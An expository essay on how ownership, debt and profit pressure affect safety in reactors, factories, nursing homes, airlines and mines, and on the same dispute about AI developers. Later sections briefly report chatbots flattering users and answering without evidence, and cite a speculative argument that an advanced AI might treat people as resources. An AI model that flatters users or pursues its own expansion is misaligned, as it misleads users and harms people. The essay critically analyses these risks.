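The US Navy and NASA operate such different machines that comparing their safety records shows little about the effect of ownership or money. When a company sells a power station, or its profits collapse, the machines stay the same, so researchers have used such changes as quasi-experiments. They have done so mostly in the United States, where many employers must log injuries at work.

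### Nuclear reactors on the open market

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned America's commercial reactors. Regulators let them charge prices that covered their costs plus a return on their investment. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent producers, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

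*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the reactors that were sold with those that stayed with regulated utilities. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at the unsold reactors from the change at the sold ones. Suppose that emergency shutdowns fall from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors, and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others. Half of the improvement at the sold reactors would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the sales is a fall of 0.2 a year. This estimate is valid only if shutdowns would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales.

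Hausman found that safety improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. The sold reactors had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These events are rare, so her estimates are imprecise. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman cites an estimate by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram of more than 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year.

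She attributes the combination to the cost of an outage. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor spends $20 to generate a megawatt-hour and sells it for $50. It earns $720,000 a day after generating costs, so a malfunction that stops it for a month costs the owner almost $22 million on top of the repairs. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less to lose. In the safety model, the sales of reactors raised *b*, the share of the loss that the owner bears, for faults that stop a reactor.

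Hausman recognises that this incentive has limits. The law caps what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so lost revenue does little to align profit with safety for the most harmful accidents. A dangerous fault that doesn't stop the reactor costs the owner revenue only if a regulator is willing to shut the plant. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has little future revenue to protect and may skip repairs. Expensive outages could make operators reluctant to stop a reactor when they should, in which case fewer emergency shutdowns would be a bad sign. The falls in fires and radiation doses are harder to explain by such reluctance.

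The improvement itself is in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less significant, and without the years 2008 and 2009 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Hausman replied in the same journal with *Comment* (2019). The replication weakens the claim that markets made reactors safer, but it does not suggest that markets made them more dangerous. Neither side could measure the most important risk, that of a meltdown.

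Many of the sellers were already private companies, which *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) describes as regulated utilities owned by investors. Their reactors passed from one group of shareholders to another, and the main change was greater exposure to the market. The sales therefore provide little evidence about Perrow's comparison of state-run and private plants, but they do test the claim that market dependence makes work more dangerous. On the available measures, work did not become more dangerous. Critics of capitalism can reply that the reactors made large operating profits, so their new owners were under little pressure to save money.

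A review for the American nuclear regulator, led by the engineer Vicki Bier, looked at earlier deregulation of US airlines and railways and of British nuclear power. *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* (Meiller, 2001) reports that Bier's team found no evidence of widespread safety lapses, and that air and rail safety improved in the long run. Some companies spent more on maintenance because breakdowns had become more expensive. But the team warned that rapid staff cuts and mergers could be dangerous. It also found a clear statistical link between financial pressure and poor safety, especially in air and rail, though it could not establish which caused the other.

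### Private equity in factories and nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, which those companies must repay, and usually sell them within three to seven years. The fund managers typically keep a fifth of the profits. If a stronger profit motive made organisations more dangerous, we would expect to see that effect in the companies these firms own.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found the opposite for American workers. They studied 395 workplaces at 114 publicly traded companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compared injuries in the four years before and after the buyout. Annual injuries fell by between 0.74 and 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the matched workplaces, or 11 to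 15 per cent of the earlier rate. The improvement began in the second year, which would make sense if new working practices take time to have an effect.

Government inspections suggest that owners preparing a company for sale did not hide injuries. The chance that OSHA found a serious violation in an unannounced inspection fell by 22 to 29 per cent from its earlier level. Employment fell by about 13 per cent, but the cuts were larger in the safer workplaces, so the new owners did not simply get rid of dangerous jobs. At Garden Ridge Pottery, a chain of shops, an executive said that administrative staff had fallen from 350 to 60.

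Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more data on daily operations and watched managers more closely. Some owners also accepted lower profits for a year or two while they reorganised. A former executive at one private equity firm said "you don't have that luxury in a public environment", meaning on the stock market. Injuries fell more at companies that had attracted many financial analysts or short-term shareholders before the buyout. Injuries did not change after buyouts of companies that had never been on the stock market, although that sample was small.

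The buyers may have chosen companies that were about to improve. Cohn and colleagues could not rule this out, though injuries at the two groups of workplaces had followed similar trends before the buyouts. They also counted mostly everyday injuries such as sprains and falls, which reveal little about the risk of a disaster.

Buyouts of nursing homes turned out much worse. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,674 American homes that private equity firms acquired in 128 deals. It followed 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and counted deaths during the stay or within 90 days of it. About one patient in six died in that period.

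A simple comparison showed only a 2 per cent rise in the death rate after buyouts, but the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide a decline in care. The researchers therefore made use of where patients lived. Those living closer to a private equity home were more likely to go there, but distance had no visible connection with how ill they were. By this method, going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by 11 per cent. That is about 18 more deaths per 1,000 patients, if 167 would have died in other homes.

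Some of the changes inside the homes could explain the additional deaths. Nursing assistants, who help patients move and keep them clean, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle medical treatment, and the sickest patients did not fare worse. The additional deaths were mainly among patients at relatively low risk, who may have depended more on the assistants.

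Gupta and colleagues compared the acquired homes with other profit-seeking homes, so their study cannot show whether charities or governments would provide better care. As with the factories, the buyers also chose which homes to acquire. The researchers compared each home with its own past, but could not rule out every other reason for its decline.

### Why the buyouts had opposite effects

The factories and nursing homes had similar new owners, so neither private ownership nor a strong profit motive alone can explain why one group became safer and the other more dangerous. Debt does not clearly explain the difference either, because buyouts generally add debt in both industries.

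A better explanation is how much harm costs the owner. An injury in a factory usually costs the owner something, and it goes into a log that inspectors can read. Cohn and colleagues also found that companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell them.

Nursing homes receive about three quarters of their revenue from government, which pays a fixed amount per day that does not depend on the quality of care. Many patients are old and confused, and earlier research found that poor official ratings did little to deter families. Because many people die in nursing homes, a death there may not look like anyone's fault. This resembles Hart and colleagues' model, in which a contractor gains by cutting quality that the customer cannot enforce. Homes that relied more heavily on Medicare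 accounted for the decline in quality, which fits this explanation.

Both research teams cite a study by Bernstein and Sheen, who found that restaurants did better in health inspections after private equity buyouts. This is evidence against the possibility that private equity firms protect workers, who can complain or leave, and neglect customers. Diners also depend on hygiene they cannot see, but inspectors check it and can penalise the owner. Gupta and colleagues cite other researchers who found that private equity increased nurse staffing in nursing homes that faced more competition and reduced it in those that faced little. Marx's account of competition would lead us to expect the reverse.

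Debt probably made matters worse in the homes. Their interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell mainly in homes with larger financial liabilities. In one of the biggest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, borrowing roughly three quarters of it. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes then had to pay rent. The chain could not keep up its payments and entered bankruptcy in 2018.

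### Profits and debt under the same owners

Researchers can use airlines to study financial strain separately from ownership. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her sample, was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

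The link between profit and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so better managers at some airlines are unlikely to explain it. Using the previous year's profits also helped her rule out the possibility that accidents caused the losses. Her main estimate is only marginally statistically significant because accidents are rare.

Profits seemed to matter most at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. In reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer incidents at small airlines, but at large ones higher profits were associated with more reports. Careful airlines may report more of their incidents, so the accident figures are more reliable. Regulators may also have watched the largest airlines too closely for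 them to cut much from safety.

Rose considered three reasons why poor airlines might have had more accidents, but her data could not separate them. Like any firm near bankruptcy, these airlines may have had both a higher *m*, the weight on resources, and a lower *b*. They may also have had less reason to protect their reputations. Rose found no increase in accident risk after the government deregulated airlines in 1978, so competition did not produce an obvious decline in safety across the industry.

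A later study complicates her finding that losses and accidents go together. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports on a researcher named Madsen, who analysed 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and most likely to have accidents when they were close to their profit targets. One possible reason is that skipping a repair might save enough for managers near the target to reach it, but not for managers far below it.

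Debt is another measure of financial strain. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examined 43,721 annual injury records from workplaces at 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22 per cent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 per cent higher the following year. Injuries were not related to debt the company took on later, which makes it less likely that accidents were forcing companies to borrow. But the amount of cash a company held had no clear effect once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with its own past.

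They therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Companies affected | Effect on cash |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cut in 2004 on foreign profits brought home | Those with profitable foreign subsidiaries | More |
| Credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Those with large debts falling due | Less |
| Changes in oil prices, 2002 to 2009 | Oil producers that also owned other kinds of workplace | More when oil prices rose, less when they fell |

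The oil analysis covers injuries only at workplaces that did not produce oil, because a higher oil price would also have encouraged faster drilling. Across all three events, injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less, especially at companies with high debts. A typical increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by roughly 8 to 12 per cent. The oil evidence comes from only 19 producers, and none of the events affected companies at random. But a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated situations to explain these results.

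Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates had lower market values. If injuries reduce a company's value, prevention can be profitable in the long run, but a company short of cash may not be able to wait for the return. In that case, making employers pay more for accidents would not be enough to eliminate the shortfall in prevention, which supports the scarcity view over a purely legal explanation.

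Lenders can add to cost-cutting pressure directly by demanding changes in how managers run a company that has broken a condition of its loan. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened after such breaches, and attributes this to cost-cutting pressure from lenders. Companies that break loan conditions are often already in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effects of the lender's demands from the effects of that trouble.

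### Pressure to meet a forecast

A company can put itself under pressure to cut costs even when it has plenty of money. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Investigators found that managers had removed the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years because this pressure was intense. BP was one of the largest oil companies in the world and could have afforded the replacement.

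Shareholders' expectations are one source of such pressure. Financial analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings, and its share price may collapse if earnings fall slightly short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22 per cent after it missed a forecast by one cent.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that American companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts had higher rates of injury and illness than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group had also given employees more work and made unusual cuts in spending that managers could postpone. The researchers put the difference at 5 to 15 per cent across 868 companies, in their own account reposted in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When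 Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Magelssen (2017), writing for Ozel's university, puts it at roughly 12 per cent.

Caskey and Ozel could not observe the pressure itself, and a company that narrowly beats its forecast may differ from others in ways they did not measure. But some companies that missed their forecasts had presumably also rushed to meet them, and counting those companies in the comparison group would make the effect of the pressure look smaller than it is.

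The forecast works much like the Soviet output target, which carried a large reward for the last few units. The airlines Madsen studied fit the same pattern, as they had most accidents when their profits were near target. A target can therefore endanger people whether or not an organisation has private shareholders, though shareholders have their own reasons to set one.

Evidence from American coal mines suggests that stock market ownership in particular can harm safety. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety worsened when publicly traded companies took over mines, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated where shareholders probably found it hard to judge what managers were doing, and where the previous owner had strong local ties. An owner who lives among the miners may lose friends and standing after an accident, so a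 sale to distant shareholders can lower *b* even if the law stays the same. Neither these sales nor the factory buyouts, where safety improved as companies left the stock market, involved state ownership.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021), however, reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. The link was stronger where boards or unions were weak, and stronger for nearby analysts than for distant ones. Managers also discussed safety more often on calls with investors when more analysts took part. Outsiders may therefore improve safety by noticing injuries, even though their demands for a particular profit may worsen it. But this is a correlation, and the larger companies that attract analysts may be safer for other reasons.

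### More money, more output

The effects of money and output are hard to separate because a company usually earns more when it sells more. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so for American metal mines. They combined three decades of world prices for 16 metals with each mine's injury reports and inspection results. No single mine has much influence on these prices, so when they rise, a mine suddenly has a reason to produce more.

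Mines became more dangerous when they were earning more. When the price of the metal a mine produced rose by 1 per cent, its total working hours increased by 0.33 per cent in the following quarter. Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15 per cent and violations of safety rules by 0.13 per cent. Longer hours and inexperienced workers did not fully explain the increase. Workers' own haste was not the only cause either, because the number of violations that inspectors blamed on negligence or deliberate acts by the employer also rose.

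Many of the mines belonged to companies that also owned mines producing other metals. If the price of copper rises, such a company can spend some of its copper profits on its zinc mine, where an hour of lost production is worth no more than before. Charles and colleagues found that injuries fell in mines when prices rose for the metals their owners mined elsewhere, so extra money protected miners when it came without a stronger reason to hurry.

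This explains how a boom can harm workers even though Rose found, as did Cohn and Wardlaw, that richer companies were safer. It also supports using separate weights for money and production time, as in the Soviet factory model, and fits the mixed effects of booms in Chinese coal mining. The researchers did not observe parent companies moving money between their mines, so they had to assume it. The effects are modest. A 10 per cent rise in a metal's price increases injuries by about 1.5 per cent.

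### Strain, visibility or ownership?

The table sets the main results beside the three positions. Several results fit more than one.

| What changed | What happened to safety | Position the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities sold reactors to producers in competitive markets | No measurable decline, perhaps a small improvement | Counts against blaming capitalism, and fits the view that who pays matters |
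| Private equity bought companies from the stock market | Injuries fell by 11 to 15% | Who pays, though relief from shareholders' short-term demands also fits the case against capitalism |
| Private equity bought nursing homes | Patients' risk of death rose by 11% | Who pays, with some support for blaming capitalism |
| Coal mines came under stock-market companies | Safety worsened | Capitalism, or who pays if local owners had more to lose |
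| Airline profits fell | Accidents rose, mainly at smaller airlines | Scarcity, or who pays near bankruptcy |
| Companies had more debt or less cash | Injuries rose | Scarcity |
| Lenders gained influence over companies | Injuries rose | Scarcity or capitalism |
| Companies only just met earnings forecasts | Injuries were 5 to 15% higher | Capitalism, or output pressure in any organisation |
| Metal prices rose | Injuries rose, but fell where only cash increased | Scarcity of both money and time |

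Of the factors examined here, ownership explains the least about safety. Private equity firms made factories safer and nursing homes more dangerous, and the reactors did not become measurably less safe under their new owners. Nearly all of these studies compare one kind of private owner with another, so they cannot show whether a state owner would do better or worse.

Financial strain is a better explanation for why safety changes over time in the same organisation. Airlines, factories and mines were all safer when they had more money and no stronger reason to hurry. After the factory buyouts, injuries fell even though debts rose, but they fell less where debts rose more, although that estimate is imprecise. Better management probably reduced injuries by more than financial strain increased them.

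The visibility of harm best explains why similar owners had opposite effects in different industries. A strong profit motive seems to protect people where harm shows up quickly and costs the owner money, and to endanger them elsewhere. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence on financial strain, because it comes mostly from comparing separate studies of industries that differ in many other ways, whereas Cohn and Wardlaw observed the same workplaces before and after their finances changed.

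Critics of capitalism can fairly point out that debt, lenders and earnings forecasts are part of a capitalist economy. The results show that financial strain makes work more dangerous, but not that a state enterprise would be under less of it. A useful test would be to track injuries in public hospitals that receive an unexpected grant. If injuries fell by about as much as they did in companies that received extra cash, that would support the scarcity view.

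None of these studies compares worker cooperatives with other firms, so they don't test Wood's prediction about worker-owned firms. The evidence on financial strain suggests that a heavily indebted cooperative would still be tempted to postpone repairs. Comparing cooperatives with conventional firms in the same industry and with similar debts would show whether the members' own risk of injury outweighs that temptation.

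## The same dispute about AI developers

Some companies that build advanced AI chose unusual legal forms to keep profit from overriding safety, so they offer a comparison that reactors, factories and nursing homes do not. As with older industries, some commentators blame capitalism for the risks that developers take, and others blame rivalry of any kind. Economists ask who pays when an AI system causes harm.

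### Blaming the economic system

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of the first view in a 2021 interview, when he said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it against us. He asked how much we would fear AI if the whole world were like Denmark. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he also doubts that AI programs will go on designing ever better versions of themselves. His remark therefore mostly concerns how employers and other owners will use AI that works as intended, not safety shortfalls.

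In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend that time with patients, or the managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. They argue that market incentives, not the technology, decide which of these happens. They do count it as a technical problem when an AI system mixes up facts or can be fooled by simple tricks, and they credit the large developers with working hard on such faults.

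Safety falls partly on each side of this division. Sanders and Schneier point out that popular AI models still flatter their users and answer confidently without evidence, because developers choose to train models that please people. Flattery is a technical fault, but incentives help explain why developers have not fixed it. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' opinions, likewise called competition "a major factor" in chatbots that say whatever keeps users talking.

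AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems built in an economy devoted to endless growth will be trained to pursue growth too, and that a very advanced system might then treat people as resources for its own expansion. They also argue that competition, profit and speed draw developers away from safety. They propose turning the main developers into non-profit organisations under collective ownership.

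The first argument is speculative, since developers train their models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise national income. The second is more plausible, but O'Neill and colleagues do not compare the safety of different developers. The research they cite in favour of cooperatives and non-profits is about meeting people's needs and protecting the environment, not preventing accidents.

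In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) looks more closely at how developers behave. Lovely cites an estimate that only 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. A single AI conference in 2021 attracted nearly 30,000 researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told an interviewer that he did not think intentions particularly mattered when competition was so intense, a point much like the one Marx made about mill owners.

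Lovely does not blame capitalism alone. He headed the relevant part of his article "Capitalism Makes It Worse". In a later interview, Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, he said that capitalist competition had driven many recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper cause was competition in general, including between countries. Lovely's *Sam Altman Would Hate It*, which announces his 2026 book *Obsolete*, treats the economic and geopolitical pressures as separate layers of the problem. He expects unregulated companies to do only as much alignment work as helps them compete, while fear of foreign rivals drives a separate race.

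Readers who replied to the Jacobin article online mostly accepted that capitalism speeds up AI, but some doubted that capitalism was the main source of danger. One pointed to the Soviet Union's nuclear and biological weapons, and to China, where the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities. Another argued that capitalism might still make a difference, because investors who buy computing power expect to profit from it, whereas politicians who spent a fifth of national income on it would gain little personally.

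Lovely replied that the leading developers were all corporations. He also argued that governments care about stability as well as growth, and are more likely than firms to bear the cost of preventing a catastrophe. The plutonium plants at Hanford and Mayak are a reason to doubt this, because the American and Soviet governments accepted great harm to their own citizens in order to produce plutonium quickly.

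### Blaming rivalry

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe competition as sharpening the trade-off between speed and safety for countries as well as companies. On this view, nationalising a developer would not remove the pressure if the government that took it over had a foreign rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that regulation can sometimes control a race within one country but is much harder to apply between countries. Rival states have no higher authority to turn to, whereas Marx's mill owners could turn to Parliament.

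An example with invented numbers shows why it may not matter what the rivals are competing for. Suppose two developers want a prize worth 100. If both take care or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 80 per cent of the time. Each developer that hurries adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster.

Hurrying then raises a developer's expected winnings by 30, whatever its rival does. If the developer would lose 200 in a disaster, hurrying adds only 10 to its expected loss, so both hurry. Each can expect a net gain of 30, compared with 50 if both had taken care. The table shows what happens when the stakes change.

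| Developer | Value of the prize | Developer's own loss in a disaster | Gain from hurrying | Added expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 100 | 200 | 30 | 10 | Hurries |
| Government that bears more of the harm | 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 50 | Takes care |
| Same government, if it thinks its security depends on winning | 200 | 1,000 | 60 | 50 | Hurries |

The second row supports Lovely's hope that governments would be more careful, and the third supports his critics. Public ownership may increase *b*, the share of the loss that the decision-maker bears, but a government may also want the prize more than a company does.

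More elaborate models give similar results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one in which dividing the industry's resources among more developers shifts resources from safety to speed. In another, two firms that share a risk of disaster may race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when they cannot see each other's capabilities. The paper itself separates the effects of impatience, harm to others and rivalry. Rivalry and harm that developers do not pay for can therefore both contribute to the same race.

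Real developers may not behave as these models assume. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that competition does not always reduce safety, and that researchers have to establish its effects in each setting. Experiments can at least show whether rivalry changes how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect named in its title. This supports the view that a race can create pressure without shareholders, but an idealised race resembles a market as much as an arms race.

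### Who pays when AI causes harm?

Some people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, including themselves. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more. This seems to contradict the economists, who expect people to take care when an accident would harm them.

But even an executive who would die in such a disaster bears only a tiny share of the harm. Suppose a delay would lower the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives on average. To an executive who values his own life at $10 million, the lower risk of dying is worth only $100,000, so he might reject the delay if it would cost him $1 million. Most people also care about their families and strangers, which should make them more careful than this calculation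 implies.

Everyday errors can cost an AI developer money by harming the businesses that buy its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency would pay more for a safer model.

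In the model, the provider first decides how much safety training to give its AI and then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add safety training of their own before they decide how much to sell. Only the businesses face fines or lost reputation after accidents. Safer AI saves them money, and the provider captures part of this saving in its fees.

The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose more training would cost £300,000 and save ten businesses £50,000 each, and the provider can capture 40 per cent of the £500,000 total. It would gain only £200,000, so it will not pay for the training. The businesses could profitably share the cost, but each negotiates only its own fee.

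Tsoy writes a business's cost for each unit it sells as

a + d/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *d* is the extra cost when safety training is minimal. (Tsoy calls this extra cost *b*, but it is not the *b* used above.) The provider trains the model on *n* examples and the business adds *k* of its own. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces errors.

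Competition gives each business another reason to invest. If a travel agency's costs fall, it earns more on its existing sales and also takes customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. Each business therefore invests more than it would if all of them were trying to maximise their joint profit.

The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to businesses whose products are fairly similar (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), with β = 1. It assumes the businesses do some of the safety training themselves.

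| Number of competing businesses | Total safety training, compared with the level that maximises joint profit | Total safety training, compared with a market of two businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% more | – |
| 5 | 53% more | 17% less |
| 10 | 100% more | 33% less |

The last column shows that more competition can still reduce safety. As rivals multiply, each business sells less, so it gains less from lowering the cost of each sale. In a very large market, total safety can rise again, because the provider's training serves every customer and becomes profitable enough to replace the businesses' own training.

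These results don't show that the market provides enough safety. The level of safety that maximises an industry's profit may be far below the level that is best for everyone. Tsoy's basic model leaves out any harm to consumers that businesses don't pay for, and the whole model leaves out catastrophes and the race to build the most powerful system. Tsoy argues that adding providers would change their fees without changing the amount of safety training, but the providers in the model compete for customers rather than to be first.

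Tsoy also examines what governments could do:

- **Audits** can require a minimum level of safety from the provider or from the businesses. They never reduce total safety training in the model, but a very strict standard may persuade businesses to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.
- **Fines** make accidents more expensive. With β = 1, safety training doubles if the cost of accidents rises fourfold. Profits fall, which may slow the adoption of AI.
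- **Subsidies** make safety training cheaper without reducing profits, but someone has to fund them. They should go to the businesses if these still do some of their own training, and otherwise to the provider.

The model assumes that inspectors enforce the rules perfectly, which the Liushenyu mine shows they may not.

In this model, if a new law moves part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody invests more in safety. Additional liability increases safety training when training can prevent most of the harm. When training cannot, the added liability mainly reduces profits and can even lower investment. The most important factor is whether anyone in the supply chain pays for the harm.

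A travel agency notices when its chatbot gives bad advice and can demand a better one, but someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may never notice the harm. People who do not use AI have no fee to withhold if it harms them. The nursing homes and factories bought by private equity firms differed in a similar way.

### Developers with different owners

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit organisation in 2015. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that its founders had worried about an incentive for unlimited profit. But it needed a great deal of money for computing power, so it created a for-profit arm. Lovely reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion in this arm from 2019 and received 49 per cent. The non-profit's board kept control and had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors.

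In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and all his staff, most of whom threatened to leave. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal disrupted a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Later reporting suggested that the directors acted because they distrusted him, not because of an immediate danger. The episode shows that the board could not overrule investors and staff, but it does not show that OpenAI would have been safer if the board had succeeded.

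OpenAI's treatment of its alignment team is better evidence about safety spending. In 2023 the company set up the team to work out how to align AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the time. The team broke up within about a year. In the Current Affairs interview, Lovely cites a report that it never received its full share. One of its leaders complained as he left that safety had taken second place to products.

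OpenAI was under pressure to increase output rather than to minimise costs. Money was easier to find than computing power, and any chip the safety team used was unavailable for building the next model. Soviet factories also had easy money and scarce equipment, but they did not have to satisfy investors who expected a return, as OpenAI did. A developer at a leading company told Lovely that its leaders wanted profit mainly as a way to raise funds, but that investors then pressed for more profit.

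Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation too in October 2025, under the control of its non-profit foundation.

This legal form has not protected Anthropic's commitments from competition. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping would do little good if its competitors carried on. OpenAI had already changed its safety policy in April 2025 so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

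Both changes fit Marx's claim that competition overrides good intentions, but they fit the rivalry view equally well, because a government laboratory with a foreign competitor could give the same reason. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. A voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it, so its rivals can gain by ignoring it.

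Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market in November 2026, nine months after the company dropped the pledge. Pressure from public shareholders therefore cannot have been the direct cause, although the company already had large private investors. If Caskey and Ozel's findings about earnings forecasts also apply to AI, the listing could add to the pressure, but it is too recent to tell.

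Google has been publicly traded for much longer, and it was making large profits from search when ChatGPT appeared, yet it still hurried. Lovely describes how it declared a "code red", changed how much risk it would accept and released its chatbot Bard over the objections of staff, some of whom called it "a pathological liar". Fear of losing customers to Microsoft can explain this haste, but a shortage of money cannot. In 2017 the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to break away because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions, but the company raised their pay and they stayed.

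Outside safety ratings of AI developers do not closely follow the developers' legal form. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received grades in the D range.

The two public benefit corporations came first, but only just ahead of Google's laboratory, which belongs to an ordinary listed company. Meta, also a listed American company, did much worse. These grades are a year old and rest heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer could get a poor grade.

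The Chinese companies' grades do not show that a different economic system is more dangerous either. Sanders and Schneier describe China's political and economic system as different, with the government encouraging technology companies to make smaller, cheaper models and give them away. But the companies still compete with one another, and Alibaba, like Google, has shareholders.

Whether a developer gives its models away may matter more for safety than its nationality. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so users do not have to pay the developer. In Tsoy's model, businesses that rely on open-weight models generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider has a financial reason to improve the models for them.

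Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest public alternative. Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built it on public computers running on hydropower, using only data they had confirmed was licensed for AI. Sanders and Schneier call it the best example of AI in the public interest. But these merits have more to do with copyright and the environment than with preventing accidents. Although its developers were not racing competitors, Apertus is also far less capable than the leading commercial models, so they had fewer dangerous abilities to control.

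### Why the comparison is weak

No public project has built AI systems as capable as the best in the world. Every developer that has done so sells products or depends on investors. The most important comparison, between a public and a private developer of equally powerful AI, is therefore not possible. A government laboratory might be slower and more careful, or it might let budget and schedule pressure weaken safety, as NASA did before the *Columbia* accident.

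The existing developers are also too few and too closely connected to separate the effects of ownership from other influences. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they chose its legal form, so good ratings could reflect their convictions rather than the form. Staff move between the companies, some investors fund more than one of them, and Google has invested in Anthropic while competing with it. OpenAI changed its structure while its models, revenue and competitors were also changing.

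Researchers also cannot count accidents, as they did for airlines and mines. The disasters that worry people most have not happened, and a good record so far may mean only that the systems were not yet powerful enough to cause one. Ratings instead measure policies, tests and disclosures, but a company can publish an excellent safety policy and change it when a rival gets ahead.

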